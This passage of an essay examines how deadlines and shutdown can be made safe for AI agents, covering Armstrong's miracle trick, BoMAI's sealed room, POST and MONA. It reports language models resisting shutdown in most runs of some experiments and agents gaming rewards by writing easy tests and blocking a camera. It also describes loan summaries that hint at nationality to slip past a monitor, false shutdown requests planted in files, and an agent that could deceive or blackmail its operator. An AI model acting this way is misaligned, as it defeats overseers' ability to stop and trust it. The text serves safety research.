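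In the earlier example, stopping was worth 10 points to the accounting agent, but a one-in-a-million chance of a billion points made carrying on worth about 1,009. Under U, stopping is worth 10 × 0.999999. Carrying on loses 1 point for lateness, so it is worth 9 × 0.999999, and the agent stops. It would still stop if its credence in A fell to 1 per cent, because stopping would then be worth 0.1 and carrying on 0.09.

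Restricting the goal to known physics also removes the doubts that keep an agent running after a hard cut-off. But no world would then count toward the goal after T, so the agent would be indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run. The designer would still need to add a penalty for lateness or a reward for being off.

The repair can go wrong if the agent can influence A. Suppose A includes the claim that the agent's clock stays accurate throughout the run. The agent finds 10 errors, but a process fails to close, so the agent expects to lose 30 points for running late. It will end with −20 if A is true and 0 if A is false, so it has a reason to break its own clock. A should cover only things the agent can't influence, such as the laws of physics and whether it is running in a simulation. The designer can leave the clock out of A, because a clock error offers only a small gain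 that an ordinary penalty can outweigh.

### Acting as if a miracle had happened

Armstrong has used the same arithmetic to make an AI act as if it believed something that it knows is almost certainly false. He calls the idea a false thermodynamic miracle. A thermodynamic miracle is an event that physics allows but makes almost impossible, such as random motion in a wire turning one signal into another. The designer chooses an event X of this kind that the AI can't affect, and gives the AI a constant utility C in every world where X doesn't happen. Its expected utility is then

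P(not X) × C + P(X) × (expected u given X)

Only the second term depends on what the AI does, so the AI acts as if X were certain. It can correctly assign X a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and still make the same choices.

In Armstrong's example, the signal "ON" travels down a wire, and the AI cares only about worlds in which a miracle overwrites it. If the AI sees "ON" arrive, it keeps acting as if the miracle had happened, because a miracle might have overwritten the signal with an identical "ON", and that is the only remaining world it cares about. One reader had expected the AI to lose interest at that point.

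An agent whose goal depends on A would be just as persistent. Evidence against apparent physics would change its beliefs but not its plans. The leverage penalty, by contrast, works by changing the agent's beliefs. Utility indifference also makes an agent act as if nobody will shut it down, which it knows to be false. The accounting agent is in a better position than either Armstrong's AI or an indifferent agent, because A is very probably true and so its plans will normally suit the world it is in.

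Even a miracle in a single wire needs a careful definition. When a reader asked what would happen if the miracle occurred somewhere else, the answer was that the definition has to include its place and circumstances. A is much harder to define because it concerns all of physics.

### Writing down the condition

The designer could list what A excludes, such as time travel, simulations and unlimited computation. But the agent would still pursue any strange hypothesis missing from the list, and one with a large enough gain would keep it running. The designer could instead require current physics to be exactly true. This leaves no gaps, but current physics is probably not exactly true, since physicists have not reconciled quantum theory with general relativity. A better wording would require current physics to be approximately right about everything that affects the agent's score. Armstrong's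 one-hour box depends on a similar assumption, that the AI has no powers beyond known physics.

If A excludes the true physics, the agent plans for worlds that do not exist. Suppose a designer in 1900 had restricted the goal to Newtonian physics, and the agent later had to use navigation satellites. Relativity makes their clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day compared with clocks on the ground. The agent could measure and correct for this, but it would act as if the cause were something Newton's theory allowed, such as bad workmanship. It might then spend its budget on better clocks, which would gain just as much.

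Excluding simulations from A also helps with testing. An agent that suspects it is in a simulated test might otherwise behave well only while it thinks it is being watched. If its goal ignores simulated worlds, it acts as if it were outside one, even when it is 99.9 per cent sure that it is being tested. The test therefore shows what the agent would do after release, provided its goal really has this form.

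If the agent becomes completely certain that A is false, every action is worth 0 to it, so it has no preferences. An ideal agent never reaches this point, because it never gives A a credence of exactly zero. An agent running on a real computer might, since the usual 64-bit format rounds numbers much below 10⁻³²³ to zero. The agent would then have no reason to cause harm, but also no reason to switch off.

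The designer can prevent this by making part of the penalty for lateness apply whether or not A is true. For example, the agent could lose up to 1 point for running late in any world. It would then prefer to be off even if A were false, and under any strange hypothesis it could save at most 1 point.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

The designer writes A and u in terms of an ontology, a model of what the world contains and how it can change. An agent that learns may replace that ontology with a better one in which the original terms mean nothing. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) named this problem an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent's goal refers to the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are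 not basic or clearly defined objects, it no longer has a way to score a state of the world.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the agent's old model to its new one. U₀ assigns a utility to each state of the old model, and φ maps each state of the new model to probabilities over old states. The agent can then value a new state by averaging U₀ over the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, a program also looks for a translation in the other direction, and adjusts both until the two models match as closely as possible. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting the effect in the new model. The two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also match.

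He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one almost perfectly, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares. As a result, only the right-hand end of the new corridor had a utility of 1, as most people would expect.

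De Blanc concedes that, "stretching plausibility a bit", the agent might instead stand one square short of the end, since that is where four squares take it. For a deadline, this kind of ambiguity would affect when the agent stops. If its new model divided time differently, the agent would have to work out which new moment corresponded to T. De Blanc says his method doesn't address time steps of different sizes, continuous models or changes to the agent's sensors. He also calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

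The agent can avoid a crisis by never giving up its original ontology, but then it must explain everything it sees in the old terms, like the agent with the satellite clocks. De Blanc considers such an agent not very powerful. Limited power may be acceptable for an hour of accounting, but probably not for physics research.

Another approach is to describe the objects the goal is about and let the agent find them in whatever model it learns. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, suggests that the descriptions could include text, images, sounds or mathematics. He expects this to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world. But if the descriptions match nothing in the learned model, the agent either fails or keeps searching for a match. A time-limited agent that can't find anything matching "one o'clock" or "off" might search well past the deadline.

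A failed translation is not necessarily dangerous. According to *ontological crisis*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, an agent might lose all ability to understand the world and so pose no threat. The worst case in the entry is an agent that keeps applying its old goals. An agent might also revise its goals in a way that nobody notices until it causes harm.

The physicist Max Tegmark expects similar trouble for goals based on what people currently believe. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he imagines an AI that has to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then learns enough about consciousness to conclude that souls do not exist. Tegmark thinks other goals, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life, might turn out to be undefined in the same way.

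He makes an exception for goals expressed purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or arrangements of particles. He argues that these are the only goals we can currently program that are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent, but he objects that nobody knows of one that would be good for people. That objection doesn't seem to apply to A, which only has to describe the world and need not be a good goal in itself. But de Blanc's temperature example shows that even a physical description can lose its meaning when the theory behind it changes. Energy may survive a change of theory better than atoms do, but it isn't guaranteed to.

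Tegmark also accepts that most tasks people give machines, such as winning a game of chess, are well defined because their context and time horizon are known and limited. An hour's accounting is such a task, but being off at every later moment is not if, as he suspects, physics has no well-defined end of time. This is another reason to reward the agent for being off during one day instead of forever.

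### An agent that works in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) is the closest formal treatment of a time-limited agent with doubts about the world. It describes a theoretical agent called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The designer doesn't have to write down A. The approach relies instead on how the agent chooses among its models of the world, and on a room that nobody can leave without ending the agent's task.

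BoMAI works in episodes, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and a human operator in the room types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the remaining steps of the episode pass at once with a reward of 0 before the door opens. The next episode begins when an operator returns and starts it. Each episode also has a time limit.

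While the door is closed, the agent can't affect anything outside. By the time it can influence the outside world through the operator, all its rewards for the episode are fixed. Taking over the world would therefore earn it no extra reward, even if it knew how. Cohen and colleagues call an agent unambitious if it has no use for power outside the room.

The room has to stop information from escaping, and Cohen and colleagues sketch a design they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by two layers of near-vacuum and two of concrete, with a metal cage to block radio waves. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and explosives destroy the room. The design assumes that information can travel only by light, matter, vibrations in matter or gravitational waves. The room therefore depends on known physics,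 much as Armstrong's box does.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions and the agent learns from them. The chance of this is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn, and it falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. They say the algorithm is nowhere near practical, because it has to consider a vast set of models that includes a correct model of the entire world.

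### The hypothesis about the memory cell

The agent learns how its rewards arise, and two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well. Its reward could be the number that the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory. The two numbers are the same unless someone has tampered with the memory. But if its reward is the stored number, the agent could trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that later changes that number to the maximum. Events after the deadline would then affect the agent's score, and it would have a reason to seek power over them.

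More experience doesn't help the agent choose between the two hypotheses, because both have predicted everything correctly, so its prior (its initial credences) has to favour the first. A goal that counts only worlds where nobody tampers with the memory would have to refer to the operator and the memory cell, but the agent learns its own models, and no part of them is labelled "operator" or "memory cell".

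Cohen and colleagues instead penalise models for the memory they use. Each model is a simple theoretical computer that receives the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. Between episodes it can use unlimited memory, but during an episode it has only ℓ cells of working memory, and its prior probability is proportional to

βˡ (β to the power ℓ), where β is between 0 and 1

A model in which rewards depend only on the room can calculate what happened outside after the episode is over. A model in which tampering affects the rewards has to predict those outside events before it outputs the rewards, so it should need more cells. If β is 1/2 and the tampering model needs 20 more cells, this factor makes it about a million times less likely at the start, and that ratio doesn't change while the two models make the same predictions.

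An expected-utility maximiser could still act on a one-in-a-million doubt. If two replies would earn the same reward from the operator, it would lose nothing by choosing the one that made helpful tampering more likely. BoMAI avoids this because it selects the single most probable model at the start of each episode and plans as if it were true. This removes the influence of improbable physics more completely than any penalty, as long as a strange hypothesis never becomes the most probable one.

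### What the theorem proves

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards for an episode don't depend on any outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. The published theorem is that as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

It rests on two named assumptions. The Prior Support Assumption is that the agent's set of models includes the true world and its set of possible mentors includes the real one. The Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model. Cohen and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

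The proof has three steps:

- After enough episodes, the most probable model is very accurate about the consequences of what the agent actually does.
- If β is small enough, the most probable model almost certainly ends up needing no more memory than the true one.
- By the Space Requirements Assumption, an accurate model that needs no more memory than the true one must be benign.

The argument relies most on the Space Requirements Assumption, but there is little evidence for it. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten tasks on a public leaderboard for game-playing and robot-control programs. For each task, they took the neural networks that scored above the median and found the one whose widest layer was smallest. They used the width of that layer as a rough measure of memory. The widths ranged from 8 to 24 for tasks whose state takes two to four numbers to describe, and were 400 and 1,600 for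 two tasks whose state takes 24 numbers. Larger worlds seem to need larger models, but the assumption is about one world that contains another, and they found no data on that. They present the comparison only as a sign that people could test the assumption.

The argument first relied on different assumptions, as edits to Cohen's forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, show. The original version made four assumptions, used a prior based on the length of each model's description, and included an antechamber where the operator would lose all memory of the episode on the way out. In May 2019 Cohen changed the prior to depend on the number of states in the model's program. He also strengthened the Useless Computation Assumption and renamed another assumption "No Grue", apparently after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about things that look green until a certain date and blue afterwards.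 The version published in 2020 dropped the antechamber and those two assumptions, and adopted the penalty for memory.

The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes the agent needs before it becomes unambitious, and for any fixed β, there may be some chance that it never does. A smaller β reduces that chance but is likely to slow the agent's learning. Suppose an accurate model of the room needs 100 more cells than a crude one. The agent then needs about 100 bits of evidence to favor the accurate model if β is 1/2, and about 660 if β is 1/100. Until then, it may plan with a poor model that the theorem doesn't cover.

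Cohen and colleagues give only an informal argument about this early period. Episodes led by the mentor can quickly teach the agent that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They expect the agent to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to plan dangerous actions there.

### What the forum objected to

Cohen offered prizes for good criticism of the first version. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety. He pointed out that a short program might simulate aliens who accurately predict the agent's observations. Such aliens could do this for years and then change their predictions to suit themselves. The published version covers this case only if every such model needs more memory than the true one.

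Dai also objected to the word "benign", since the agent would manipulate the operator's mind if that earned the maximum reward. In his example, an operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The agent would answer no even if the truth were yes, because a yes would send the operator out of the room and end its rewards. Cohen accepted that the agent can only do tasks that an operator can judge without leaving, and the later title describes it only as unambitious. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, similarly argued that people would get answers that only look good. Cohen replied that if the agent is harmless outside the room, people can safely keep adjusting the set-up until its answers improve, for example by asking the agent to criticise its own earlier proposals.

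Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. This reply works if the operator recognises the threat, but it doesn't help an operator who unknowingly carries out a harmful plan.

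In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai asked why a human mentor has to do the exploring. Cohen answered that the automatic methods he had considered would make the agent insatiably curious, so it would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code". His concern is close to Omohundro's worry about a machine that investigates reality without limit. BoMAI avoids the problem by leaving exploration to a mentor who would never try such things.

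Christiano's most serious objection was that the first version's theorem didn't need its special treatment of memory. Whenever a false model led the agent to tamper with its memory, that model's prediction would differ from the true model's, and the agent would trust the model less if the prediction was wrong. This could happen only a limited number of times, so the agent would eventually stop trying even without the special treatment. A theorem about the distant future can therefore hold even if the agent makes several catastrophic attempts first. Christiano also doubted that the special treatment would prevent these attempts, because other false models could cause the same problem.

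Cohen replied that he had looked for a proof that didn't rely on dangerous trial and error, one in which the agent learns to predict the effects of tampering correctly without ever trying it. He also considered letting the mentor control all the early episodes, but found that this would delay the agent's own predictions becoming reliable, and there would still be a period when a confused agent might be dangerous. He couldn't think of a plausible harmful model for that period, but he gave this little weight because it had taken him months to notice the hypothesis about the memory cell.

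## What trained AI systems show about stopping and short horizons

The agent in the sealed room, like the others so far, plans to maximise a quantity that its designer chose. Developers don't write such a quantity into a large language model, the kind of neural network behind current AI assistants. They adjust billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs score well in training, and they can't tell from these numbers what the finished system values. So it is unclear how much of the argument about stopping applies to these systems.

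### Does a trained system have a utility function?

One objection is that a mind need not divide into a part that reasons and a utility function that gives it its aims. Economists often treat stock-market traders as if they maximised profit, which works well enough for studying markets, but most traders wouldn't commit murder for money. A complex system's aims and methods may be too entangled to separate. A mathematician could still construct a function that fits all the system's past choices, but if it merely lists them, it can't be used to predict the next one.

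This matters for improbable physics because applying the stopping inequality requires a value for the possible gain. The accounting agent has one, but a language model asked to check the same ledgers may have no settled value for correcting 10²⁰ errors inside a simulation. In that case, we can't use the inequality to predict what the model will do.

Even a system that maximises something may have many goals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that staying on can help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Predicting whether the system will avoid shutdown then requires knowing how it weighs the two.

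The usual reply is that the model describes what a capable planner has reason to do, however it stores its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) summarises an argument of this kind by Turner and colleagues. Suppose an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down permanently. The two rooms lead to a total of four possible final outcomes, and shutdown is a fifth. If the agent's goal ranks these five outcomes in a random order, shutdown comes first only one time in five, so most goals give the agent a reason to avoid it.

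This is a good reply about off switches, but it gives less support to Shulman's objection. To avoid an off switch, a system only has to notice that it can't finish its job once it is off. To keep running because of improbable physics, it also has to multiply a tiny probability by a huge gain and act on the result. Training may give it little practice at this. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening in each training run, it has about a 90 per cent chance of never happening in 100,000 runs, in which case training has nothing to reward or punish. A system might still learn to reason this way from books about expected utility, or by extending what it learned from larger probabilities.

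### Training agents to have no preference about run length

Thornley's proposal, POST, is one of the few repairs that researchers have tried to train into real systems. He describes it as a third line of defence, after training agents to do what people want and training them to dislike resisting shutdown. Either could fail because developers reward the wrong behaviour, because the agent learns the wrong lesson from correct rewards, or because nobody can check which lesson it learned. He expects POST to be easier to train because it is simpler and depends on the length of a run, which is easy to observe. Judging whether an agent is resisting shutdown is harder because it depends partly on what people want, since an agent may postpone its shutdown by satisfying its user or by manipulating them.

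An agent without a preference between two lengths should sometimes choose each. Ordinary training doesn't encourage this, because an agent that can see everything relevant about its situation always has a best policy that involves no randomness. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proposed a reward that falls when the agent keeps choosing the same length. The agent faces the same small puzzle many times without remembering its earlier choices. On attempt i, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

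reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. After ten long runs in a row, an agent that collects everything in the next run earns 0.59 if that run is long and 1.69 if it is short. The agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing each length half the time. Dividing by m stops long runs from earning more just because they contain more coins.

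In the first experiment, Thornley and his co-authors reported that very simple agents moving around a single grid learned both to collect coins well and to vary the length of their runs. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained small neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. They measured neutrality on a scale that, with two possible run lengths, goes from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for choosing each half the time. The networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 under two training methods. This is far from perfect neutrality, since an agent that chose one length about 79 per cent of the time would score 0.75. The networks also collected 11 and 18 per cent more of the coins available in runs of their chosen length than networks with ordinary rewards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that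 the randomness kept these networks from memorising the training grids.

A later version of the study, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports on two language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained them on 2,048 written problems, each offering a good and a bad short run and a good and a bad long run. They then tested the models on 500 new problems of a kind the training had not covered. In these, the model could make a long run more likely by accepting a lower score at each run length. Doing so raised its expected score, so a maximiser would accept the trade and a neutral agent wouldn't, as in Thornley's paperclip example.

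| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Problems on which paying was the likeliest answer | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training clearly carried over to the new kind of problem, but neither model became neutral in Thornley's sense, which requires never paying. If Qwen sampled its answers to five such choices from its own probabilities, it would pay at least once about 83 per cent of the time, though it would almost never pay if it always gave its most likely answer.

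The controls also suggest that the two models learned slightly different things. When influencing shutdown was better for runs of every length, the trained Qwen model favoured it, as a neutral agent should. The trained Llama model remained reluctant, which the theory doesn't predict. It may have learned partly to avoid interfering with shutdown in general, which many designers would welcome.

The researchers measured the probabilities that each model gave to labelled answers and didn't observe it acting as an agent. They plan tests in more realistic settings. They also acknowledge the concern that making POST robust may be as hard as making a system share human preferences. If so, POST would be a poor safeguard against failing to make a system share those preferences.

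### Rewarding one step at a time

Another approach limits how far ahead training makes a system plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn a first step whose only purpose is to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this credit. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each action by

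reward = immediate reward + overseer's approval

An overseer, either a person or another AI system, bases its approval of an action on how useful the action looks for the future, without waiting to see what happens. The system being trained can therefore learn a long plan only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system rewarded this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

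The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and earned points when it passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy. It scored high on its own tests, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

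The second setting used made-up loan applications. A language model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor for mentions of nationality failed to detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

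In the third setting, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid, but it could get more reward by blocking a camera and pushing in two. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from data that the MONA team released for a neural-network version. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of runs and did what the designers wanted in 7.7 per cent. The MONA agent cheated in none and did what they wanted in 99.9 per cent.

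Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many steps ahead the grid agent planned, and found that it was more likely to cheat with a longer horizon. But when they added errors to the overseer's judgement, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, so a designer who shortens the horizon needs a more accurate overseer.

MONA's horizon is a moving window, which can lead an agent to postpone its shutdown forever. A window of one step avoids this if the overseer approves of reading ledgers until one o'clock and of switching off afterwards. The agent would then lose approval by waiting even one step, and no later gain would count. If each step's reward also has an upper limit, the agent can't expect an enormous gain within the step, even under a strange hypothesis. But the overseer has to know when it is one o'clock.

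MONA also limits performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a mistake and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to play such a move, because an overseer wouldn't have seen its value in advance. They don't recommend the method for today's systems, because they expect people to be able to detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

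The benefit can disappear if the approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The model being trained learned to send hints about nationality to the copy. Heath instead replaced the grid's perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples. His best agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of runs. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it probably hadn't learned enough to do the task.

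MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. It also controls only what training rewards, so a model that acquired a long-term goal in some other way could still pursue it. Even if training rewarded a system one minute at a time, a designer can't conclude that it cares only about the next minute.

### How often language models comply with shutdown

The best-known measurements come from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

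An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interrupted its task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction cut its rate to 2 per cent.

Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspected that the original instructions were ambiguous, since they asked a model both to finish the problems and to accept being shut down. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of several conditions. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

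| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that the model must accept shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

With the clearer instructions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs each. The team concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though it doesn't rule one out. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well, even when the team tried them in its version of the experiment, so the exact wording matters.

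A commenter objected that a model may see that shutdown would prevent it from finishing a task and still give more weight to a direct order. On this view, a model that follows clear instructions to shut down may still have a reason to resist. The last row of the table fits this interpretation, because Omohundro's argument also predicts that an agent has much less reason to stay on once its job is done.

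That row is clearer evidence against endless checking. Bostrom's paperclip maker would have gone back to check its answers, but none of the three models delayed its shutdown. However, zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and these models, unlike the paperclip maker, had a direct instruction to shut down.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the Palisade study covered one harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of situations. They inserted shutdown requests into records of two sets of programming and computer tasks and into recorded conversations with software developers. Seven recent models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 records, for 63,000 tests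 in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

Overall, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4 per cent on the developer conversations. The researchers had run a smaller test before adding the signature check. They had also hidden false shutdown requests in files and data that the models read, where the right response was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

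| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | False requests obeyed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the check, the models that were best at accepting genuine requests to stop also tended to be the easiest to stop with false ones. A low rate of non-compliance may therefore mean only that a model stops for anyone who tells it to.

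The stated reasons for continuing were mostly ordinary. On Terminal-Bench 2, 39 per cent of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious and 22 per cent put the task first. Few of the responses that called the request suspicious used the signature check. These models often continued without settling a doubt they could easily have settled, which is almost the reverse of Shulman's machine, which investigates endlessly because it is unsure. Some also continued after confirming the signature, which accounted for 61 per cent of non-compliant responses in the developer conversations. Another AI model classified the reasons, and Biyani and colleagues caution that what a model writes may not be what caused its behaviour.

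The request most like a time limit was a warning that the model had used 95 per cent of its budget of tokens, the units of text it processes, and had to stop. Without the signature check, models failed to comply with this warning more often than with any other request, at rates of 21 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 31 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. In one response, Kimi K3 treated the limit as a reason to hurry and finish a repair. Non-compliance on SWE-bench Verified also rose from 0.3 per cent early in the records to 1.2 per cent near the end, partly because more responses mentioned that the work was nearly finished. But on Terminal-Bench 2 it peaked near the middle and fell afterwards, so the models didn't generally become harder to stop as they approached the end.

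### Testing improbable physics directly

None of these experiments tests how an agent responds to improbable physics. The shutdown requests came as interruptions rather than at a deadline the model had known from the start, and no model had to weigh stopping against a tiny chance of a huge gain. The neutrality problems given to Qwen and Llama come closest because they state probabilities and scores, but the researchers didn't test how the answers changed as the gain grew without limit.

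Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a task with a known deadline, a point for each success and a penalty of 1 point for running late. At the deadline, they would tell the agent that there is a small chance, p, that the clock is wrong and that carrying on will earn G points. They would keep p fixed, raise G tenfold at a time, and record the value of G at which the agent works past the deadline in half of its runs. They would then repeat the test with a different p. The stopping inequality gives the following predictions.

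| Agent | p = 1 in a million | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises an unlimited score | Carries on once G passes about 1 million | Carries on once G passes 999 |
| Can gain at most 100 points of utility | Always stops | Always stops |
| Ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 | Always stops | Carries on once G passes about 1,000 |

A language model might follow none of these patterns. If it complied equally often at every value of G and p, its behaviour would probably depend on instructions or habit rather than on expected utility. To test a neutral agent, the researchers could instead let it delay a timer by giving up some of its score. Its answers shouldn't change as G grows, as long as this trade lowers its score in runs of every length.

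The Google DeepMind results show that the wording of the instructions could easily spoil such a test. The test measures obedience if the instructions give the deadline priority over the score, but if they don't mention priority, a failure to stop may reflect confusion. The researchers would need to run both versions, and include runs in which the task is already finished and G is zero, to separate the effect of the possible gain from a tendency to finish the work.

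The model would also have to believe the stated odds. In a third of Gemini's non-compliant runs under the original instructions, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. This suspicion was correct, and a model that shares it might reasonably give the strange alternative a much higher probability than one in a million. The researchers could let the agent inspect the program that draws the random number and separately ask the agent how likely it thinks each outcome is.

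Telling the agent the odds doesn't test the hardest part of Shulman's objection, in which the agent has to think of the strange possibility for itself. A second experiment could offer no special gain and instead give the agent two clocks that disagree by a second, a minute or an hour. The researchers could measure how long the agent keeps checking after the deadline, and whether it checks for longer when its ordinary work is worth more.
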